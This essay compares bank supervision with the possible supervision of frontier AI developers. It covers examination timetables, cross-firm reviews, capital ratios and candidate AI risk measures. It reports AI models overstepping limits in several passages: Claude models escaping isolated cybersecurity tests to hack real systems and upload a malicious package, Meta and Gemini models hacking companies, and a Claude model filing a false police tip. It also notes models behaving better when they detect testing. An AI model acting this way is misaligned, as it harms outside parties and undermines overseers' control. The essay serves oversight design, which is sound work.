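Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and its successor, Opus 4.7, ten weeks later, on April 16. If a supervisor had started planning an examination of Opus 4.6 on the day it came out, with ten weeks of preparation followed by a four-week core phase, the core phase would have started on the day Opus 4.7 was released.

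| Step | Federal Reserve timing | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning begins | 8 to 12 weeks before the start | February 5 |
| Managers vet the scope memo | At least 50 days before the start | February 25 |
| Entry letter goes out | 37 days before the start | March 10 |
| Company sends documents | 7 days before the start | April 9 |
| Core phase begins | | April 16 |
| Core phase ends | Varies; four weeks assumed | May 14 |
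| Managers vet the findings | About 35 days after the end | June 18 |
| Results letter goes out | Within 60 days of the end | July 13 |
| Company sends its plan for repairs | Within 45 days of the letter | August 27 |

The examiners would have begun work on the day Anthropic replaced the model. The results would have come 158 days after planning began, more than twice the gap between the two releases. The Federal Reserve may change its timetable as it updates its manuals, but even if a bank supervisor halved every stage, the process would take 79 days, which is still longer than that gap.

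Some questions about an AI developer can wait five months for an answer because they concern arrangements that usually outlast any one model. For example, examiners could ask whether the safety team can delay a launch. They might review the company's last five launches to see who objected to each, who overruled the objections and what reasons they gave. They could also examine how the company screens people with access to its model weights, and whether it has rehearsed its response to a theft.

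If a company will start using a model next week, its supervisor cannot wait five months to learn whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. The supervisor also needs an answer within hours or days if someone may be copying the weights or a model is acting on systems it should not be able to reach. The dedicated team would have to handle these cases with the developer's own test results and, if necessary, an emergency order.

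Slow examinations can make fast decisions about new models more reliable. Suppose examiners spend the spring checking whether a developer's biology tests are difficult enough and whether staff report every attempt. A supervisor with only a week to judge the summer's model can then put more trust in its test results. That trust would not last long, because developers have to replace their tests as models improve.

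The Federal Reserve's quick examinations, carried out by three to five people, save time partly because examiners ask fewer questions and sometimes do little or no transaction testing. A supervisor of AI developers could also limit the scope of its examinations, but it should still run tests. A developer's written policy is weak evidence of which systems a model can actually reach, and a security engineer may be able to check that access in an afternoon.

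A supervisor may also know too little about a new practice to write good questions. The Federal Reserve can then begin with an in-depth monitoring project, which relies mostly on the bank's existing reports, and decide afterwards whether to examine the topic. This approach would suit topics such as AI agents that supervise other agents, where nobody yet knows what good practice looks like.

### How a European inspection differs

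European law requires the ECB to give a bank only five working days' notice of an on-site inspection, although banks often hear earlier. The ECB can arrive unannounced if a warning would undermine the inspection. Short notice would matter more at an AI developer than at a bank, because an engineer can change the settings of a test environment in minutes, while a bank would struggle to rewrite thousands of loan files in a month. A company with 37 days' warning might close a gap before the examiners arrived, and they might never learn how long it had been open.

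The ECB also keeps inspectors more separate from the joint supervisory team, which follows the bank all year. A head of mission leads the inspection independently of that team, though its members can take part. The inspectors work at the bank, discuss a draft report with it and deliver their findings. The joint supervisory team then decides what the bank must do and follows up. At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, the examiner in charge can come from the dedicated team that supervises the bank.

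The European arrangement gives a captured supervisor less chance to influence the evidence. But inspectors who do not know the company need time to learn how it works, and their fieldwork can last for weeks or months. A supervisor of AI developers could combine the two approaches by having an outsider lead the examination, with one member of the dedicated team taking part.

A rough timetable for an AI examination might total 45 days: ten days to agree on the questions, seven days' notice, two weeks of examination, and two weeks to review the conclusions and write the letter. This would leave less time for second opinions, so the supervisor should give the company a quick way to dispute errors.

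### Whether examiners need to sit in the building

The Federal Reserve now calls the core phase of an examination "onsite/virtual." If the team works remotely, the examination starts when the team begins its analysis. In 2020 the Federal Reserve still expected liquidity examiners to attend meetings in person where possible, and to make every effort to do so when leading a detailed discussion.

The OCC keeps examiners in the offices of the largest banks throughout the year. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices and visit when they need to. They can also require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, who may spend weeks inside the bank on a single problem. The British approach reduces daily contact between supervisors and bankers but relies more on the bank to send the right documents.

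The strongest case for stationing inspectors on site comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each plant site. They walk around the plant, watch operators in the control room and can respond quickly in an emergency. They can also spot problems, such as a leaking pump or a blocked fire door, that may not appear in any document until somebody notices them.

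Bennett thinks AI supervision will resemble bank supervision more than nuclear power supervision, because examiners can do nearly all of it remotely. The one likely exception he names is direct study of a model's internals, meaning its weights and the activity inside the network as it runs. He would have examiners do that work at the company's offices for security reasons.

There is some evidence that access affects what bank examiners conclude. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, tried to predict banks' supervisory ratings from public information. Six financial ratios explained about 68 percent of the variation. Adding other data from the banks' regulatory reports, and market data for publicly traded banks, raised the figure only to 71 percent. They attribute the rest to examiners' private information and judgment. They also found that differences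 between actual and predicted ratings were linked to access to information, using measures that included whether the examination was on-site and how far the bank's headquarters was from the Federal Reserve's office.

This suggests that visiting a bank changes its rating, but not that it makes the rating more accurate. Examiners who meet managers in person may learn more, or they may come to like them. Supervisors may also choose to visit the banks that already worry them. There is much less public data on AI developers, so an examiner who relied on it would probably miss far more than an outsider judging a bank.

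Bennett is right that an AI supervisor does not need to station examiners permanently at every developer, but his exception is too narrow. Examiners would also need to visit data centers, because a remote team cannot check whether a guard will let a stranger follow an employee through a locked door. Some employees may also say things in person that they would not put in an email or repeat on a recorded call. The law should therefore let examiners enter at short notice, even if they do most of their work elsewhere.

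### Comparing several firms in one review

A horizontal review examines the same topic at two or more firms. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, last updated in 2023, called these reviews a "hallmark" of the program and made them central to its yearly plans. They helped supervisors see how much risk banks were taking, how widely their practices varied and which banks needed stronger controls.

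In a common-team review, the same examiners go to every bank. They can directly compare what they find, but they need more time if they visit the banks one after another, and they may know little about each one. In a common-scope review, a different team takes the same questions to each bank. The teams can work at the same time and use what they already know about their banks, but one team may be stricter than another. The Federal Reserve can also combine the two forms, and it can adjust the questions for a bank with an unusual business.

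Each bank still has its own examiner in charge, who writes a memo about that bank. The leader of the review then writes a memo comparing the banks. When the review also covers banks outside the largest group, reviewers normally vet the results twice, first bank by bank and then across all the banks. The second vetting can catch cases where two teams treated the same weakness differently.

The Federal Reserve prefers to examine one bank alone when an issue matters much less at other banks, requires detailed knowledge of that bank, or is too urgent to wait for a comparison. It also has less need to compare banks when everyone already understands what good practice is.

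Comparing banks can reveal a change that looks unremarkable at any one of them. The Federal Reserve gives its staff, as an example, part of a letter to the largest banks about their liquidity in 2022. The letter warned that customers, especially wealthy and institutional ones, had become quick to move their deposits in search of better interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, was outside the program for the largest banks. A warning might not have saved it, but its case is a reason to share general lessons with firms outside a review.

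In April 2026, Guynn and Williams told staff to stop horizontal reviews of large banks unless the deputy director of supervision decides that the benefits to the banks under review or to the financial system outweigh the costs. Examiners must measure each bank against supervisory expectations, not against the bank with the best practice. They must also give the banks the results, including the comparisons, in confidence.

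Banks have long complained that horizontal reviews turn one bank's best practice into a requirement for all of them. The complaint is reasonable, because a bank that spends twice as much as it needs to on a control should not set the standard for the others. A review of eight large banks also takes up a lot of their employees' time.

The argument is weaker for AI. Bank supervisors have decades of guidance to measure a bank against, whereas an AI supervisor would have to find out what developers do before it could set sensible expectations. There are also fewer companies to examine. But the supervisor should not treat the best of three companies as safe, because all three might be doing badly.

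### A review of test isolation at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in a September assessment that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

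Other developers had similar problems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. All of these tests should have been isolated, so a supervisor could examine the three developers together.

A single team would suit this review because the problem is new and there are no agreed standards for isolating such tests. Six security engineers could spend two weeks at each of the three companies. At the $300,000 salary assumed earlier, their pay would come to about $200,000. Even with the companies' own costs added, the review would probably be worthwhile if it prevented one serious break-in.

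The examiners would ask all three companies for the same evidence.

| Subject | What examiners would ask for | What they would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Settings for every test environment; permission to try to connect from a sample | Share of environments with a way out, and who approved it |
| Instructions | The exact text the model received in each test | Whether it told the model to stop if a target might be real |
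| Passwords and keys | A list of those the model could reach | Whether any worked on real systems |
| Detection | Logs from the first outside contact onward | Time until someone noticed, and whether that person worked for the company |
| Shutdown | Staff schedules and records of practice drills | Time needed to stop a running test |
| Notification | Messages to the organizations affected | Time between discovery and warning |
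| Repairs | Changes since the incident; a repeat of the failed test | Whether the model can still get out |

The examiners could compare the companies even without a common reporting standard. If Anthropic measured detection time from a model's first contact with an outside system and Google measured it from the first automatic alert, the examiners could use both companies' logs to recalculate the times from first contact. They could also try the connections themselves, as bank examiners might watch staff restore a backup.

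A later case shows why detection belongs on the list. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, but the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip. Examiners would want to know what the company's logs recorded in July and why nobody had acted on it.

Visiting the companies in turn could distort the comparison. If the team reached Meta four weeks after Anthropic, Meta would have an extra month to prepare. The supervisor could reduce this problem by requiring all three companies to save their settings and logs on the same day, before the first visit. It would also need access to Google DeepMind's staff in London, who might have run some of the tests.

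A review on the bank timetable would come too late to contain the immediate danger. If planning had begun on July 30 and taken ten weeks, the examiners would have started on October 8. On October 9, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on more real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. After six weeks of visits and 60 days of writing and review, the companies would have received their letters on January 18, 2027.

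A supervisor should therefore have sent a few engineers to each company in August to check whether its tests could still reach the internet, and told the company to disconnect any that could. The supervisor could then have used the longer review to find out why the isolation failed and which precautions worked best.

The team would need some minimum expectations before it compared the companies. For example, a test environment should have no route to the internet unless a named person has approved one, and someone should be able to stop the test at any time. All three developers might already claim to meet these expectations. The examiners could check those claims and use what they learned to write more detailed expectations for the next review.

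The supervisor would learn more by adding a developer that had reported no break-ins. If the team found the same open connections there, the company might only have been lucky, or it might have missed an incident. If its tests were properly isolated, the other three would have a working example to study. A fourth company would also make it slightly harder for each developer to recognize its rivals in the comparison, although removing the names would not hide much with so few firms.

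## What capital and liquidity ratios do for bank supervisors

Bank examiners can start from ratios defined in law and minimums that every large bank must meet. Examiners still need to use judgment, but the ratios settle many questions that an AI supervisor would have to argue about. For example, a team comparing how AI developers isolate their tests would first have to decide what counts as good enough.

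### Three ratios and one small bank

The risk-weighted capital ratio usually counts common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is essentially the shareholders' money. The leverage ratio counts tier 1 capital, which also includes some preferred shares.

- Risk-weighted capital ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets
- Leverage ratio = tier 1 capital ÷ total assets
- Liquidity coverage ratio = readily saleable assets ÷ expected net cash outflow over 30 days of stress

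This example again uses a bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, and assumes it has no preferred shares. *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) gives the risk weights below, except the zero weight for cash.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the Federal Reserve | $5 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Treasury bonds | $15 billion | 0% | $0 |
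| Mortgages | $40 billion | 50% | $20 billion |
| Corporate loans | $40 billion | 100% | $40 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $60 billion |

The bank owes $50 billion to households with insured deposits, $30 billion to businesses with uninsured deposits, and $12 billion to holders of its long-term bonds. Under the liquidity rule, the bank must assume that 3 percent of the household deposits and 40 percent of the business deposits will leave within 30 days, for a total of $13.5 billion. If it can subtract $1.5 billion of incoming loan payments, the net outflow is $12 billion.

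Suppose the bank loses $3 billion on corporate loans and businesses then withdraw $15 billion. The bank pays them with its cash and the $10 billion it gets from selling Treasury bonds at full value.

| Ratio | Required | At the start | After the loss | After the withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | 7% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Leverage | 4% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Liquidity coverage | 100% | 167% | 167% | 83% |

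The bank breaches its liquidity limit first, once about $13.3 billion has flowed out. Its leverage ratio improves during the run because it has fewer assets and the same capital.

If the bank had instead lost more on its loans, it would have broken the 7 percent limit at about $4.1 billion in losses and the leverage limit at about $4.2 billion. A bank with more Treasury bonds and fewer loans would hit the leverage limit first, because that ratio counts a Treasury bond the same as a risky loan. This makes the leverage ratio a useful check on bad risk weights but can also discourage banks from holding safe assets.

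Regulators eased a version of the leverage ratio for the largest banks from April 1, 2026. *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements* quotes Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman's argument that regulators had set the requirement using forecasts of safe assets that proved badly wrong. Michael Barr, another governor, objected that the change cut required capital at the largest banking groups' bank subsidiaries by $219 billion.

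### How a stress test becomes a capital requirement

The 7 percent requirement in the example combines a fixed minimum of 4.5 percent with a stress capital buffer of 2.5 percent. The largest banks must also meet the GSIB surcharge. A bank that dips into its buffer can keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and executive bonuses.

Each year the Federal Reserve projects large banks' balance sheets a little over two years ahead under a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). A bank's stress capital buffer is the largest projected fall in its CET1 ratio plus four quarters of dividends, measured as a share of risk-weighted assets, with a minimum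 of 2.5 percent.

Suppose the example bank's ratio would fall by 3 percentage points and it plans to pay $300 million in dividends, or 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is then 3.5 percent and its total requirement is 8 percent. The extra percentage point means it must hold another $600 million of capital.

The projected fall in the banks' combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. The Levy Economics Institute's note attributes this to higher projected income, much of it from high interest rates, rather than to smaller losses. The scenario also assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, so a bank can pass easily even if high unemployment and high interest rates together would hurt it.

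On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve Board voted 6 to 1 to change its stress test process, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will publish its scenarios and any material changes to its models for public comment every year. The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Those proposals counted a model change as material if it moved any bank's projected ratio by at least 0.2 points or the average by at least 0.1, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

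From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average the results of a bank's two most recent tests. It expects the two rules to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level. When the Federal Reserve (2025) applied averaging to that year's results, the 1.8-point fall became 2.3 points because the 2024 test had been harsher. When risks are growing, averaging lowers the figure instead. If the projected fall rose from 2 points to 5, the bank's buffer would at first reflect only 3.5.

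### Openness and gaming

Banks have a fair complaint about secret tests, because an error in a model they cannot see may force them to hold billions of dollars in extra capital. Waller (2025) argues in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that openness makes the Federal Reserve more accountable and should improve its models.

Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, had explained the danger in an October 2025 dissent with the same title. Once banks can read the models, they can buy assets whose losses the models underestimate. Suppose the published model projects losses of 2 percent on a type of loan that a bank expects to lose 6 percent in a recession. If the bank adds $10 billion of these loans, the test shows $200 million of losses when the bank expects $600 million. Several banks may make the same trade, which would leave them all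 exposed to the same mistake. A bank could also buy hedges that reduce its losses on the test date but would be hard to maintain in a real crisis.

Barr also expected banks to contest the assumptions that raised their requirements but not those that lowered them. He calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve said changes to its income model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last because the income model relied on banks' own estimates.

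The Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase, but did not estimate how much it would reduce banks' capital. This omission is serious because the case for publishing depends on that figure. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the test should stop setting capital requirements and become a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. Supervisors could then change the scenarios without warning, but they would need another way to adjust each bank's capital requirement to its risks.

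### What supervisors use the numbers for

A default by an airline, a fall in bond prices and a fine for money laundering are different kinds of loss, but all reduce a bank's capital, so supervisors can add them together and see how much capital is left. This common measure also lets supervisors compare banks. If one bank has a CET1 ratio of 9 percent and another has 13 percent, an examiner has reason to ask why, though the difference may reflect how the banks measure risk.

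Capital protects depositors from supervisors' mistakes as well as bankers'. Examiners could overvalue the example bank's corporate loans by $4 billion, and the bank would still meet both capital requirements. They would not need to predict which borrowers would default. A supervisor of AI developers has no such cushion if it wrongly judges a model to be safe.

A low ratio can also force supervisors to act. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. Under current rules, an insured bank is undercapitalized if its CET1 ratio falls below 4.5 percent or its leverage ratio below 4 percent. It must limit its growth, generally stop paying dividends, and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls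 to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over, unless they document why another course would be better.

The capital trigger makes it harder for a friendly supervisor to delay action, but it can come too late. Loan losses reduce capital only when the bank recognizes them, and the GAO concluded in 2011 that capital often lags other signs of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized, the highest category, shortly before it failed.

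Numerical requirements can help a supervisor in court, but they need a statute that authorizes them. In 1983 a federal appeals court threw out part of an order requiring the First National Bank of Bellaire, in Texas, to hold capital equal to 7 percent of its assets, because the OCC had not shown why the bank needed that much. Congress then authorized regulators to set minimum capital levels for individual banks and to treat a shortfall as an unsafe practice. When the Bank of Coushatta in Louisiana challenged its requirement, the same court ruled in 1991 that judges could not review the level the regulator had chosen.

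The procedure for setting stress scenarios still matters. Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it should have put the scenarios through public notice and comment, American Banker reported in *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. The September 2026 changes gave them much of what they wanted.

### How the numbers misled supervisors

In the 2000s, international rules began letting large banks use their own models to calculate risk weights. If a model cut the weight on the example bank's corporate loans from 100 to 60 percent, its CET1 ratio would rise from 13.3 to 18.2 percent without any change in its loans or capital. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loan data and found that banks using such models systematically underreported risk, especially the banks that stood to gain more from it.

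Honest modelers can disagree too. When the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans in 2013, their answers differed enough to move a 10 percent capital ratio up or down by as much as 2 percentage points at the most extreme banks. The committee later limited how far banks could use their own models to reduce their capital requirements below what a standard formula would give.

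Under proposals from March 2026, American regulators would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk. The regulators would still let banks use models for trading risk, but without the Basel limit. Barr objects in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that the standard formula would become a ceiling on the requirement for trading risk instead of a floor. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Board is due to vote on final rules on December 10.

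Before 2008, capital requirements for trading relied heavily on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. It does not measure how large the losses are on those rare days. A portfolio that earns $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $1 billion on the other has no value-at-risk at the one-in-a-hundred threshold, because the loss is too infrequent to count. Many models also relied on prices from the calm years before the crisis.

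Value-at-risk can miss large losses, as it did at the Swiss bank UBS. The bank bought protection against the first few percent of losses on some top-rated mortgage securities, then treated the positions as fully hedged, so they added nothing to its value-at-risk. Top-rated mortgage securities accounted for a large part of the $18.7 billion it lost on American mortgages in 2007. Regulators have since added calculations based on periods of market stress, and the newer Basel standard measures the average size of the worst losses.

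Capital ratios can also leave out losses that have already happened. Suppose interest rates rise until the example bank's $15 billion of Treasury bonds would sell for only $12 billion. If the bank intends to hold the bonds until they mature, it can keep them on its books at roughly what it paid, and its capital ratios stay the same. If depositors then withdraw $15 billion, the bank uses its $5 billion of cash and has to sell bonds with a book value of $12.5 billion to raise the other $10 billion. The $2.5 billion loss on the sale, together with the earlier loan losses, reduces its capital to $2.5 billion. Its CET1 ratio drops to 4.4 percent and its leverage ratio to 3.1 percent, so it is undercapitalized.

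Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported a CET1 ratio of about 12 percent at the end of 2022. It also had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. The March 2026 proposals would make banks of its size count unrealized losses on bonds they might sell, a change Barr supports. But these banks would still not have to count losses on bonds they plan to hold to maturity, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's unrealized losses.

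### Operational risk

Operational risk covers losses from fraud, staff mistakes, failed systems and outside attacks, so it is the part of bank risk closest to what could go wrong at an AI developer. Regulators have never found a good way to measure it. From the 2000s, international rules let large banks use their own models to estimate the yearly loss they should exceed only once in a thousand years. A bank with ten years of records had only about a 1 percent chance of having experienced such a year, so it had to rely on other banks' losses, invented scenarios and assumptions about how large a disaster could be. Small changes in those assumptions could change the estimate enormously.

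In 2017 the Basel Committee abandoned these models because they were too complex and their results hard to compare. It replaced them with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and expenses, with an adjustment for past losses that countries can switch off. In March 2026 American regulators proposed their own formula, based on a bank's business volume (OCC, 2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the calculation that now determines most of the very largest banks' requirements includes no charge for operational risk.

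The formula for operational risk capital gives every bank a number that it cannot easily manipulate, but it relies on business volume, which is a poor guide to how well a bank is run. Two banks that do the same amount of business must hold the same capital even if one has never tested its backups, so examiners still have to check for such failures themselves.

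## What could serve as risk measures for AI developers

A capital ratio lets supervisors track one bank, compare several and decide when to act, and the capital itself absorbs losses. An AI supervisor could use several numbers, but most of them measure how capable a model is. Risk also depends on how well the developer guards the model.

### Training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six, since each weight takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The developer knows this figure before training begins, so it can tell a supervisor about a large model months before anyone can test it.

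Training compute is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some kinds of training yield more capability than others for the same compute, and gives reasoning training as the main example. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might keep every training run below 10^26 operations, as Anthropic did with most of its 2026 models, and still stay at the frontier without slowing its research.

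*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only to identify models for closer scrutiny, and basing decisions about safeguards on tests and risk assessments. ARI would keep a compute threshold for now but wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability. Bank regulators similarly use total assets to decide which banks to watch closely, without treating size as proof of reckless management.

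### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. The developer shows the model text it has not seen, notes the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 1 bit per token, and if it always gave one quarter, the loss would be 2 bits.

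In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers set limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit to not crossing them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's newest internal model had a loss of 0.225, against 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. These figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily put together a shared set of texts for measuring loss.

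Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's own index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

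### Capability indexes

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the statistical method, item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who answered different questions. The method places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and predicts a result of 50 percent where the two are equal. A model can therefore be scored without being tested on every benchmark.

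Anthropic's newest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, which could account for some of the difference.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. If so, the internal model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 is not necessarily a bigger improvement than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A bank's capital ratio does have such a scale, since each percentage point is worth the same amount of money to that bank whether the ratio is 5 percent or 15.

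### Task length

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A result of ten hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours, however long the agent takes.

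In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Opus 4.6 could finish, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A bank's capital ratio measured that imprecisely could be anywhere from 4 to 50 percent. METR had too few long tasks left to separate the best models, and in May it warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. It added longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

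The trend in task length is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift every model's task length up or down by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A supervisor could use the measure to track how fast frontier AI is improving, but would find it hard to justify treating a developer at 35 hours more strictly than one at 25.

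Test tasks also differ from ordinary work because they come with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

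The right figure depends on the danger. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so benchmarks may be a fair guide to the danger from hacking. The workplace figures are probably better for judging how soon AI could take over a developer's research.

### Help for a novice

An uplift test measures misuse more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model. The uplift is the difference in their success rates. If 10 of 40 people succeed without the model and 16 of 40 with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +35 points, so the model may not have helped.

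The research group Active Site ran a larger trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. According to results published in February 2026, 5.2 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. But the trial took place the previous summer, and developers had released better models before the results appeared. A supervisor could require stronger safeguards after a bad result, but would usually have to decide about a new model before a trial of it had finished.

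### Alignment test scores

Alignment tests look for behavior that developers do not want, such as deceiving users or getting around restrictions. In a typical automated audit, one AI model puts the tested model through invented situations and another grades the transcripts. Kaplan published average scores for misaligned behavior in four recent Claude models, where lower scores are better. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

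On these figures, Fable 5.2 is the best behaved. It also showed the most awareness of being tested, so Kaplan treats the evidence as preliminary. An average can also hide rare disasters, which was the problem with value-at-risk at banks. A model that behaves slightly badly in every test can score the same as one that behaves perfectly in nearly all and terribly in a few.

### Incident rates and probabilities of catastrophe

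An incident rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026. To turn that count into a rate, a supervisor would need to know how many tests could have reached the internet.

A clean record is limited evidence of safety. If a company has seen no serious incident in a million sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean about 3,000 incidents in a billion sessions. Companies that search harder for incidents also find more, so a supervisor should treat a rising rate as a reason to examine a company and be slow to reward a low rate.

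Researchers have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by asking experts or building models. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These estimates cover the whole world, and a supervisor could not divide them among developers.

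Estimates are uncertain even when experts study a single company. In November 2026, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

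Quantitative risk models break a disaster into steps. In late 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks carried out with AI. They estimated the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance of success at each step and the damage, then used benchmarks and expert judgment to work out how AI changes each number. If 1,000 groups each attempt one attack a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs victims $5 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. A new model that raises the success rate to 3 percent adds $50 million. If experts think the new rate could be between 2.2 and 6 percent, the estimated added damage ranges from $10 million to $200 million.

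Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of damage to a reactor's core in a similar way, by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The US regulator's benchmark is less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. The comparison with AI is limited because engineers have decades of records on pumps, and because a hacker or a misaligned model, unlike a pump, might look for weaknesses in the safety system.

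### Insurance and reserves

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the expected loss, then adding its costs and a margin for uncertainty. A developer could also set aside its own reserve. Insurance and reserves are the only candidates that resemble capital, because they provide money to pay for losses.

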